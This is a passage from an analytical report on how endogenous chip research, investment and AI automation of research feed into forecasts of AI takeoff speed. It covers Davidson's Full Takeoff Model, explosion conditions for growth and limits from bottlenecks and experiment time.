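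| Doubles at once, then grows 7% a year | 33 times | 250 times | 105 times |

All three models fit steady past growth perfectly. In the third row, both versions of the research equation eventually reach 32 times the old trend, because r is 5 and effort has doubled once. λ determines how quickly they get there. With λ at 1, price-performance would start growing 70% a year the moment effort doubled, and it is hard to believe a chip industry could respond that fast. This suggests a lower λ, a delay between research and results, or both.

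In the second row, price-performance diverges slowly from the fixed trend at first. After five years without growth in effort, it would be 13% to 22% below the trend, depending on λ. Because chip prices and generations change unevenly, a forecaster could easily mistake this gap for noise.

Anyone who extends the historical trend also assumes, usually without stating it, that research effort will keep growing as it did before. If effort grows 6.8% a year, it will need to reach about four times today's level to sustain the trend for another 20 years. Cotra's forecast allows price-performance to double about 21 times before it reaches its ceiling. With r at about 5, that implies roughly another 18-fold rise in effort, as much as the industry managed between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run just to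 stay in place.

### Problems with the calibration

Transistor counts are an imperfect stand-in for price-performance. They leave out a chip's price and how much work each transistor does, and they rise when manufacturers simply make larger chips. *GATE* uses an estimate closer to what AI forecasters need, based on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022 and credited to Davidson. In that estimate, r for hardware is about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, so switching from transistors to FLOP per dollar may not change the central value much.

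The choice of price trend can still change r substantially. If effort had grown 6.8% a year throughout, Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years would imply an r of about 4, Epoch AI's current rate about 6, and AI Impacts' quarter-century trend about 8.5. This comparison is rough because the trends cover different periods and effort probably grew at a different rate in each. An r estimated from a period with many one-off gains, such as shorter number formats, will also overstate the returns to later research.

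A different error is to calibrate r with research effort measured in people and then forecast with effort measured in dollars. Suppose R&D spending grows 11% a year and researchers' pay grows 4%. Effort, measured as the number of people the money could hire, then grows only about 7%. A modeller who takes r = 5 from Bloom and colleagues and applies it to the 11% growth in spending will get price-performance growing 55% a year instead of 35%.

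Dividing by an average wage solves only part of the problem. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is already spending heavily, some of any extra money bids up the price of scarce inputs, and the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. Bloom and colleagues reply that R&D spending already allows for differences in talent, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total. That works if pay closely tracks research ability, but less well in a sudden boom, when several companies compete for the same few specialists and raise everyone's pay.

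A λ below 1 changes β and the speed of response, but not r. When Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with λ at 0.75, research productivity in chips fell 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, which gives a β of about 0.15 and an r that is still about 5. They also suggest that λ may be lower in the short run, because doubling research within a year creates more duplication and a worse shortage of talent than doubling it gradually. *GATE* likewise sets λ for hardware well below 1. A short-run value is better for forecasting how a sudden surge of AI investment would affect chips, even though the historical record consists mostly of gradual growth.

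A more basic objection is that something else may drive both series. Erdil and colleagues note that money may flow into a field because it looks promising. If a discovery in physics makes many easy improvements possible, chip companies will spend more and chips will get better, and a naive analyst will attribute all of the improvement to the spending. The usual remedy is to find an event that changed research spending but could not have affected progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in computer chess and found none they trusted.

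Learning from production may also account for some of the gain. Factories get cheaper and more reliable as they make more chips, even without formal research. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) compared forecasting rules across 62 technologies. Curves based on cumulative production and on time did almost equally well, because production had usually grown exponentially. For chips, this means that research, production and time could each plausibly explain the same smooth curve. A model that credits everything to research will exaggerate what an increase in R&D can achieve if production stays the same.

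Causation may even run backwards. Bloom and colleagues observe that chip research programmes often treat the next doubling of transistor density as a target. If companies set the target first and then spend whatever it takes to reach it, effort rises because each doubling is harder to achieve. The estimate of β could still be about right, because it measures how much more each doubling cost. But the data would not show that spending twice as much would have brought the next doubling forward.

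Finally, research takes years to show up in products. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, delivered its first prototypes for extreme ultraviolet lithography in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technique in volume around 2019. A modeller can represent a delay of L years by using the effort of L years ago in the equation. If effort has grown steadily, the length of the delay can't be estimated from past data. With effort growing 6.8% a year, the effort of five years ago is always 29% below today's, and a larger θ makes up the difference. But after a jump in effort, a five-year delay keeps price-performance on its old path for five years. For forecasts of AI in the next few years, the assumed delay can therefore matter more than the exact value of r.

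### Whether chip research follows sales

The research equation links effort to progress. To make hardware respond to an AI boom, a model must also link chip sales to effort.

The best causal evidence that larger markets attract more innovation comes from medicine. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used changes in the age structure of the US population, which alter the market for a drug but not the science behind it. It found that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% to 6% more new drugs. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois and colleagues, 2015) used data from several countries and found that a 1% larger market led to only about 0.23% more drugs based on new chemical compounds. Both results support demand-pull, but they differ too much to provide an estimate of how strongly chip innovation responds to market size.

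The annual reports of Nvidia, ASML and TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips) show the following changes.

| Company | Period | Growth in sales | Growth in R&D | R&D as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Fiscal 2023 to 2025 | 4.8 times | 1.8 times | 27% to 10% |
| TSMC | 2019 to 2024 | 2.7 times | 2.2 times | 9% to 7% |
| ASML | 2019 to 2024 | 2.4 times | 2.2 times | 17% to 15% |

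Over five years, R&D at TSMC and ASML grew almost in proportion to revenue. Nvidia's R&D grew by about three quarters in two years, but its revenue rose so abruptly that R&D fell far behind. A model that holds R&D at a constant share of revenue would have overestimated Nvidia's R&D in fiscal 2025 by a factor of nearly three. Letting R&D move towards a target share over several years seems more realistic.

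These figures suggest that a boom could have only a weak effect at first. Nvidia's R&D grew about 0.36% for every 1% increase in sales. At that rate, doubling sales raises R&D by 28%. With λ at 0.5, this raises the growth rate of price-performance by 13%, from 35% a year to about 40%, and only after the delay between research and products. The accounts don't prove that sales caused the extra research, since good research also increases sales. ASML could sell more machines after 2019 partly because of its spending on lithography in the preceding decades.

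Downturns are a harder test, because sales then fall for reasons that have little to do with the quality of recent research. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001. Intel's revenue dropped 21% that year, but its R&D spending fell only 3%. Micron, which makes memory chips, lost half its revenue in fiscal 2023 but kept its R&D spending almost exactly constant. TSMC's sales fell about 4% in 2023, while its R&D spending rose 12%. Companies seem to protect research spending in bad years, probably because a firm that skips a generation of chips may never catch up.

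Supporters of the technology-push view can take all this as evidence, because a company's research can't depend very closely on sales if it hardly changes when revenue halves. They can also argue that the supply of good projects and experienced engineers limited Nvidia's research during its boom, so most of the new revenue became profit.

But a company may keep spending on R&D through a slump because it expects sales to recover. R&D spending should therefore depend on the market a company expects in five or ten years, and some companies have cut back when that outlook worsened. In 2018 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries stopped developing its most advanced manufacturing process because it did not expect enough customers to justify the investment. Intel protected its research in 2001, but in 2024, after years of losing ground to competitors, it announced more than 15,000 job cuts and a plan to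 reduce its combined spending on research, marketing and administration. Both firms' rivals kept investing, so industry-wide research effort may have changed much less.

A modeller who accepts this evidence would make chip R&D depend on a slow-moving average of past or expected sales rather than on current revenue. A sales slump of a year or two would then barely affect price-performance, while a lasting change in chip companies' expected sales would affect it more and more over the following decade.

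## Letting investment and AI labour drive chip research

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023, companies and governments fund the researchers and equipment that improve chips, and AI takes over research tasks as it becomes more capable.

Both ideas predate Davidson's model. Economists had already modelled machines taking over one task after another, and Davidson says his version most resembles Robin Hanson's model from around 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argued that AI would accelerate its own development but did not quantify this. Davidson combined these ideas with Cotra's compute requirements in a simulation that anyone can run with their own inputs.

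### One cycle of the model

The simulation repeats the same calculation at each short time step. It starts with the effective compute of the largest training run so far, which determines the tasks AI can do. In the best-guess version, a training run equivalent to 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and one equivalent to 10^36 FLOP produces AI that can do all of them. An AI counts as able to do a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to use it within a year.

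AI then takes over those tasks in chip research, software research and the production of goods and services, as long as there are enough chips to run the copies needed. Chips are rarely the limit, because training an AI takes far more compute than running it.

In chip research, automation adds to effort in two ways. People move to the tasks that AI can't yet do, so if AI does half of them, twice as many people work on each of the others. AI can also do its own tasks in much greater volume than people did. The full *Takeoff speeds report* first writes this in a simple form that leaves out most bottlenecks:

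R = K^0.3 × L^(0.7 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.7 × f)

Here K is laboratory equipment, L is the number of researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI for chip research, and f is the automation share. As f rises, research effort depends less on people and more on compute, which grows much faster. Davidson's growth rates compound continuously, so 100% means a 2.7-fold rise in a year. If C grows at that rate, AI adds 0.7 × f × 100% to the growth of research effort. Once f reaches about 25%, this exceeds the 17% a year that he expects from people and equipment after investment starts rising rapidly. With bottlenecks, f must be somewhat higher.

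Automation also raises world output, which leaves more money for chips and training runs. Once AI can do 6% of tasks, investors and governments "wake up", in Davidson's phrase, and research spending and training budgets grow faster in the model.

The extra effort goes into the research equation and raises price-performance. A similar equation models improvements in algorithms. With a bigger budget, better chips and better algorithms, developers can do a larger training run, which produces AI that can do more tasks, and the cycle starts again.

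### The assumptions about chip research

Davidson estimated r much as Bloom and colleagues did, but he measured hardware progress by price-performance instead of transistor counts, and used cumulative research instead of yearly research. He also extended their spending data to later years.

| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of price-performance | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
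| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

He chose 5.2. Because he measured research in inflation-adjusted dollars for both the calibration and the forecast, he avoided mixing people with money.

Spending on chip research grew about 4% a year after inflation from 2000 to 2020. The model continues that rate until investors respond to AI, then raises it to 17%. The 17% comes from loose comparisons. US defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. R&D at ASML and Nvidia grew 17% and 19% a year between 2016 and 2021, but at TSMC only 4% to 5%. Davidson calls his investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and would be surprised by a rate below 8% or above 35%. His central guess has held up reasonably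 well so far, since R&D at both TSMC and ASML grew about 16% a year, before adjusting for inflation, from 2019 to 2024.

Faster growth in research spending takes a long time to improve chips much, because decades of past research outweigh a few years of larger budgets. If yearly spending has long grown 5% a year and then switches to 17%, cumulative research is growing only about 8% a year after four years and passes 10% after about eight. With λ at 1 and r at 5.2, the doubling time of price-performance falls from 2.7 years to 1.3 years after eight years, and it approaches nine months only in the long run. Three years after the switch, price-performance is only 16% above its old path.

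Davidson worries that this response is too slow, because research budgets might jump at once. If spending doubled at the switch and then grew 17% a year, price-performance after three years would be about two and a half times what it would have been on its old path. But he doubts that the field could use so much new money productively.

Spending can't grow at 17% forever, so the model caps it. The cap is 1% of world output in the summary and 3%, or about $2.5 trillion a year, in the full report. Starting from $70 billion, spending would take about 15 years to reach the lower cap and 21 to reach the higher one, so neither would restrain a takeoff that lasts a few years.

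The model delays the use of better chips in two ways. It tracks the chips made each year separately from the stock already installed, so a new design spreads only as factories produce it. Users can also add a lag between finishing a design and starting to manufacture it. The right lag depends on the improvement. Existing production lines may be able to make chips with a better layout, whereas a change such as extreme ultraviolet lithography can take more than a decade.

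Davidson gets an effect similar to Cotra's ceiling by letting r fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits, so each doubling of research produces fewer doublings of price-performance than the last.

The last of the main assumptions is how far the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. A parameter called ρ (rho) sets how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. At zero, the model reduces to the simple equation above, and more negative values mean tighter bottlenecks. Davidson's best guess is −0.5. If AI does a fraction f of the cognitive tasks, moving people to the others multiplies research output by 1/(1 − f). Unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks can multiply it by at most a further 1/(1 − f)^2. The combined gain is therefore:

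| Share of tasks AI does | Gain from moving people | Maximum gain with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Even AI that could do every cognitive task would need laboratories and test equipment. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour, without additional equipment, would speed up chip research about 100-fold.

### How long takeoff lasts

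The length of takeoff depends on how much more effective training compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much.

The evidence for that figure is indirect. Comparing successive language models suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude, while comparing brain size and ability in people and animals suggests about two. The gap could also be small because partly automating a job is awkward, so companies may do little of it until AI can do nearly the whole job. Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

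| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate with rising investment only | 8 years |
| Full model with rising investment only | 12 years |
| Full model with AI doing research and other work | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

Adding AI labour cuts takeoff from 12 years to 5. The median is lower still across runs with varied inputs, partly because Davidson rejected combinations of inputs that implied AI was already doing much more work than it really was, which reduced the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Some runs also let AI automate research more easily than other work. Four fifths of the runs give a takeoff of between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

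The same runs show how unevenly price-performance accelerates.

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for price-performance to double | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Years for algorithmic efficiency to double | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

For most of the decade, chips improve more slowly than in Cotra's forecast. The large gains come in the last two years, when AI does much of the research. A four-month doubling is hard to believe for a technology that depends on physical experiments and new factory equipment. Even if AI could design chips that quickly, most of the chips in use would still be older ones.

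Davidson's slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* splits takeoff speed into its parts, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute per year.

| Source of growth | Previous decade | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Better price-performance | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

At the total rate, crossing a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude takes about 2.7 years. It would take about 2.9 years if price-performance kept improving at its old rate and nothing else changed. Making chip research respond to AI therefore shortens takeoff by only two or three months in this rough calculation. The true effect is somewhat larger, because better chips also help AI do more software research.

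### How much the hardware assumptions matter

To find out which inputs mattered most, Davidson moved each one from a conservative value to an aggressive one and kept the others fixed. For takeoff speed, he ranked these seven highest:

1. the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. the gap between that and the compute needed for 20% of tasks
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel, which is λ in the research equation
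4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier it is to automate AI and chip research than other work
6. how far unautomated cognitive tasks hold back research
7. how far a developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer

The list omits the returns to chip research, the growth of chip R&D, the delay before new chips arrive and the physical ceiling. But three of its inputs (the relative ease of automating research, the strength of bottlenecks and λ) affect chip research as well as software research. A hundredfold rise in effort initially makes progress about 25 times faster if λ is 0.7, but only 1.6 times faster if λ is 0.1. A modeller can therefore get hardware progress badly wrong even with an accurate value of r.

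The ranking also reflects how uncertain each input is. Davidson's historical estimates of r for chips differ by less than a factor of two, while the range he allows for software, 0.8 to 5, spans more than a factor of six. Software returns would therefore rank higher even if both technologies mattered equally. The ranking applies only to takeoff speed, not to the date takeoff begins.

### Comparison with Cotra's forecast

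Davidson kept Cotra's basic calculation, in which training compute grows until it meets a requirement, but changed almost everything that determines how fast compute grows.

| Input | Cotra | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years until it nears a ceiling | Depends on cumulative chip research, with returns that fall near physical limits |
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2 to 2.5 years up to 1% of US output, then grows 3% a year | After investors respond, grows about 2.6-fold a year at first, then doubles every 3 years up to about 1% of world output |
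| Algorithms | Compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | Efficiency doubles 1.25 times when cumulative software research doubles |
| Compute requirement | Median of about 10^35 FLOP for transformative AI | Ten times higher, because AI must do all cognitive tasks, with lower thresholds for some of them |
| AI's own contribution | None | Grows with the share of tasks that AI can do |
| World economy | Grows at a fixed rate | Grows faster as AI automates work |

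Before investors respond, the endogenous model predicts slower chip progress than a fixed trend does. Growth in cumulative research had been slowing for decades, and the model continues that slowdown through the 2020s. If cumulative research grows 4% a year, price-performance doubles only every 3.3 years. Replacing a fixed trend with a research equation may therefore produce a later date unless investment or AI labour raises research effort soon enough.

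In Davidson's simulations, investment and AI labour drive chip research. His median date for full automation is 2043, ten years before the date he gives for Cotra's approach, even though his target is more demanding. For a requirement near the median, he attributes about six years of the change to AI that speeds up research and economic growth before it can do everything, and about two years to faster growth in spending. The six years include effects from chips, software and the wider economy, so they do not isolate the effect of endogenous hardware progress.

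### Objections and replies

Chip research in the model responds to AI but not to chip sales. Once AI can do 6% of tasks, human investment switches to a faster growth rate, and research budgets would keep growing at that rate even if sales then collapsed. Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out investors' incentives and calls the assumption that replaces them "hacky", but says he needed only a rough overall rate. A rough rate works for forecasting a continuing boom, but not for studying a fall in demand.

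A stranger problem is that assuming full automation needs more compute can make the switch happen earlier. The model's code spaces the compute thresholds for the easiest tasks according to the gap between 20% and 100% automation. If a forecaster decides that full automation needs 1,000 times more compute than the best guess, but leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged, the code spreads out the easier tasks as well. The threshold for 6% automation then falls about tenfold, from 10^30.7 to 10^29.7 FLOP. Investors respond about two and a half years sooner, so chip research accelerates earlier.

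The argument for this design is that whatever makes the hard tasks differ widely in difficulty probably makes the easy ones differ too. That may often be true, but it isn't when the change affects only the last few tasks, such as those that need a much more expensive kind of training. A user can avoid the problem by setting the early thresholds separately.

A related objection is that whatever slows takeoff may also make AI less helpful. This would weaken one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner because partly capable AI arrives earlier and has more time to help. If research tasks depend heavily on one another, for instance, ρ might be −1.25 instead of −0.5. AI that did half of the tasks could then raise research output at most 3.5-fold, not 8-fold. Combining that value with a gap of seven orders of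 magnitude, and removing the option of letting AI think for longer, gives both a slower takeoff and later full automation. Davidson's 10,000 runs allow for some links between inputs, so their range of results is a better guide than a rule based on changing one input at a time.

Extrapolating r also seems to ignore how close today's chips may be to the limits of their technology. Davidson replies that the research equation already makes each doubling harder than the last, and that he also lowers r as price-performance rises. He adds that a new kind of hardware could improve faster than today's chips. But he did not investigate particular technologies, so the model can't show whether a replacement will be ready when current chips reach their limits.

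The simulation starts with 16 million people in chip research, which Davidson considers 10 to 100 times too many. The figure comes from multiplying the world's population by the sector's share of world output, which overstates the number of people because chip researchers earn far more than the average worker. The error has little effect on the results, because the number of people matters mainly for whether there are enough chips to replace them with AI, and training compute is nearly always the tighter limit.

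The choice of which research to count matters more. Davidson starts from about $80 billion a year, roughly what the whole semiconductor industry spends on R&D. Spending on AI chip research alone was much smaller and probably growing faster. He thinks the narrower measure suits short forecasts, in which designers adapt existing technology to AI, while long forecasts need a broader one that includes materials science. He therefore says the model may understate progress in the near term and overstate it later.

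Recent data fit the first half of that. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023, well above the 23% to 30% that the model gives for the years before investors respond. Even if investors had responded at the start of 2023, rising human investment alone would give an average of only about 36% a year over the next three years, the bottom of Epoch's interval.

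## Testing whether AI-driven chip progress would sustain itself

Once AI does some of the work of chip research, better chips let companies run more AI, which can do more chip research. This loop may speed up or slow down, depending on how much each round adds. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* derives a condition that separates the two cases. Its lead author is Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, and his co-authors are the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek.

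### The explosion condition

Their model tracks AI labour, the amount of work that AI systems can do. AI labour grows when the economy buys more chips, when price-performance improves and when software becomes more efficient. It goes into four sectors: the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research on all other technology (A). Growth is explosive if

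f_Y + r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + r_A × f_A / (1 − α) > 1

Each f is the automation share of a sector, and each r is the returns to research in a technology. The term 1 − α is the labour share, the fraction of the economy's income that goes to workers.

The formula comes from tracing the effects of a 1% rise in AI labour. If AI does a share f_S of software research, research effort rises by f_S percent, and software efficiency eventually rises by r_S × f_S percent. Price-performance rises by r_H × f_H percent in the same way. Output of goods and services rises by f_Y percent once factories and other capital have grown to match, and spending on chips rises with output. Progress in other technologies also raises output, by r_A × f_A percent at first. Some of that extra output pays for new buildings and machines, which raise output again, so the formula divides by 1 − α to include these later gains.

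The sum of these effects is the further rise in AI labour caused by the original 1% rise. If the sum is below 1, successive rises get smaller, and growth settles at a steady rate that depends on outside inputs such as population. If it is above 1, they get larger and the growth rate keeps rising.

The calibration sets r_S at about 1, r_A at 0.32 and the labour share at 0.6. It sets r_H at 5, the familiar estimate from past spending on chip research. These values give the following thresholds.

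| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Software research only | About 100% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| All four sectors | 13% |

Hardware has a low threshold because its past returns were so high. One percentage point of automation in chip research counts for as much as five in software research or goods production. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' short summary of the work, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, puts the ratio between chip research and goods production at about ten, but the values above give five. Automating all research outside software and chips would contribute only 0.53, so it could not pass the test alone.

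Growth speeds up well before the threshold. According to the same summary, automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating another five percentage points would make growth accelerate without limit, so a small error in the automation share matters much more near the threshold than far below it.

### A case where the hardware choice decides

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI. AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in each of the other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. A singularity is a date at which the growth curve becomes vertical, so that the model's quantities go to infinity. With r_S at 1, the sum is

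0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 1.33

The simulation leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, and the paper describes it as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation. The paper also warns that the singularity may be many decades away when the sum is only slightly above 1.

At these values the economy passes the test even without AI in chip research, because the sum would still be 1.08. But r_S is uncertain, and a modestly lower value changes the result. With r_S at 0.8, the terms are:

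| Source | AI does 5% of chip research | AI does no chip research |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hardware research | 0.25 | 0 |
| Other research | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.13 | 0.88 |

With 5% automation outside software, including chip research, the hardware assumption determines whether growth is explosive when r_S is between about 0.67 and 0.92. In that range, growth is explosive if AI contributes to chip research but not if price-performance follows a fixed trend. Above it, software progress alone is enough for explosive growth, and below it, growth isn't explosive even with the hardware feedback loop.

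The result also depends on r_H. In this example, the total falls below 1 if r_H is less than about 2.5, which is half the standard estimate.

An economy that fails the test can still grow fast. Suppose price-performance keeps doubling every two years on a fixed trend. With a total of 0.88, the other loops eventually make AI labour double about eight times as often, or once every three months, which is about 17-fold growth a year. The growth rate then stops rising, whereas in the explosive case it keeps rising as long as the condition holds. The two economies could look similar over a few years, so a forecaster who wants to know how fast AI will improve by a given date should run the full model instead of relying on the threshold.

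### Forethought's three loops

The explosion condition covers partial automation. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a note from Forethought, considers what happens after AI has taken over all the work. It estimates r separately for the software, chip-technology and chip-production loops. A loop accelerates on its own if its r is above 1. When several loops run together, their r values add, as the terms do in the explosion condition.

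For software, they cite estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image classification and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These are based on how much computing power software needs for a fixed task. Including the new tasks that better software can do raises the estimate, while accounting for a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. They cite one overall estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

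For chip technology, they start from the same value of 5 as the explosion condition and adjust it several times.

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, counting all inputs to chip research | About 5 |
| Count only cognitive labour, assumed to be 60% of inputs | About 3 |
| Better chips also train more capable AI | About 6 |
| The easiest improvements run out | About 4 |
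| Current chip technology is near its limits | Lower, but still comfortably above 1 |

In the historical estimate, price-performance doubles five times each time research effort doubles. That estimate measures effort in money, which pays for laboratories and test equipment as well as researchers. AI can supply more thinking, but it doesn't automatically supply more equipment, so the figure is cut from five to three. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, doubling it while equipment stays fixed raises research effort by only about half, which is enough for three doublings of price-performance.

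The next step doubles the result, because better chips increase both the number of AI researchers and their ability, whereas doubling a human research team only adds people of the same ability. Chips with twice the price-performance can run twice as many AI researchers and also train a more capable model. Davidson had estimated that doubling the size of a training run makes each operation of the finished AI two to four times as productive. At the lower figure, doubling price-performance doubles AI labour twice. This step fails if extra compute stops producing more capable AI, and that would also weaken the chip-production loop.

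The case for applying the first cut in the explosion condition depends on whether equipment spending grows with the economy. With r_H cut to 3, automating chip research alone becomes explosive at 33% instead of 20%, and the example above falls from 1.13 to 1.03. But research laboratories can buy more equipment in a growing economy. If their equipment budgets keep pace with output, the equipment adds about as much to price-performance in that example as the AI labour does, and the total rises to about 1.18. The cut therefore suits a decade of rapid economic growth less well than a short burst of progress in which AI labour grows much faster than laboratories can install equipment.

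The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can build chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, so r is about 1 before anyone improves the robots. Any improvement raises r above 1, though scarce raw materials could lower it again. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give these probabilities that progress would accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints.

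| Loops running | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% |
| Chip production | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

These are rough judgements, not calculations from the values of r. If r for chip technology were known to be 4, the probability would be close to 100%. The estimate is 35 percentage points short of 100% because past returns might not continue under full automation. The combined figures also allow for shared causes of failure. If software and chip technology succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one of them accelerated on its own would be over 80%. The note gives 75% because the same problem could stop both. For example, greater intelligence might not help much with research.

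### How long each round takes

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill define chip technology as the cognitive research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and treat it as virtual, like software. A chip engineer might object that much of this work is physical. Researchers have to make and measure test wafers to find out whether a new process works, and more cognitive work doesn't get wafers through a factory much faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* focuses on software partly because hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

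The returns to research don't capture this kind of delay. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop its generation time and shows that this time determines whether a singularity is possible. He starts from a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over the research. The first doubling after that still takes two years, but the next takes one because the AI researchers now think twice as fast. The one after takes six months, and computer speed becomes infinite four years after AI takes over.

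That result requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds lasting a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on would fit, but rounds lasting a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit. If every round takes at least some fixed time, no gain per round is large enough to produce a singularity, though growth can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger gain than the last.

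The table adds diminishing returns to Solomonoff's model. It assumes that AI does all the chip research, that the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to price-performance, and that the first doubling takes two years. The last column also assumes that no doubling can take less than a year.

| Chip research | Years until singularity, no minimum time | Gain after ten years, with minimum time |
|---|---|---|
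| No diminishing returns (λ = 1, β = 0) | 4.0 | 510 times |
| λ = 1, β = 0.2 | 4.7 | 460 times |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 8.3 | 320 times |
| Fixed trend, doubling every two years | Never | 32 times |

The two middle rows have the same r of 5, but one reaches its singularity three and a half years before the other because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. Their ratio, r, determines only whether the loop accelerates, so a modeller who knows only r can apply the explosion condition but can't estimate when the singularity would occur.

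With the minimum time, there is no singularity and the three accelerating cases end up close together, but after a decade they are still at least ten times ahead of the fixed trend. So slow experiments are a strong objection to a singularity but a weaker one to the claim that AI would greatly speed up chip progress.

It is hard to judge how far the minimum time could fall. Better simulation could replace some physical tests, and a new layout for an existing manufacturing process needs fewer tests than a new process does. Ord expects practical limits on how quickly manufacturers can produce a new generation of chips, especially when the chips require a new method. He also notes that people who use these models rarely expect them to hold all the way to infinity. A model can describe a long period of acceleration accurately even if it fails later.

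### Tasks that AI cannot do

The thresholds of 13% to 20% depend on the model's assumption that more work on automated tasks can always compensate, at a constant rate, for a shortage of work on the others. If AI does 20% of chip research, every doubling of AI labour raises research effort by the same 15%, even after AI labour has grown a millionfold.

In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, AI that does 20% of the tasks can at most double research output. If each automated task gets 100 times as much labour as each human task, then at that model's bottleneck setting (ρ = −0.5) another 1% of AI labour would raise research effort by only about 0.024%, not 0.2%. With an r_H of 5, the hardware term in the explosion condition, which is r_H times this response, would fall from 1 to about 0.12. An economy exactly at the threshold would therefore drop far below it because AI labour had become abundant.

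Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks of this kind matter, but reply that AI would also keep taking over new tasks, and that growth can still be explosive if AI does so fast enough. In the same example, if automated tasks get 100 times as much labour, AI would have to do about 71% of chip research, instead of 20%, to bring the hardware term back to 1. That may happen if AI has already mastered software research. But it is far more demanding than 20%, and anyone who quotes the lower threshold should say that it assumes no bottlenecks.

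Growth could surge temporarily even if some tasks are never automated. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that automating many tasks in less than a decade could make growth briefly explosive despite substantial bottlenecks. For chips, this would mean a large one-time rise in price-performance followed by slower progress.

Economists lack good measurements of how strong the bottlenecks are. Benjamin Jones shows in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. The simple form of the explosion condition includes the share of tasks explicitly, lets AI's productivity rise without limit and assumes there are no bottlenecks.

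### Returns measured on the past

The estimate of r_H comes from decades in which research effort grew about 7% a year, but in an explosion, effort might double every few months. Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that past returns aren't enough to determine what would happen then.

The usual research equation allows for duplicated work by letting λ fall below 1, but it still implies that enough researchers working at once could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of engineers could, within ten minutes, double the productivity of a factory that builds robots, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, often several times over. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could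 run many of those tests at once. He calls such tools parallelization technology, and in his model the available tools limit how much research effort is useful at any moment.

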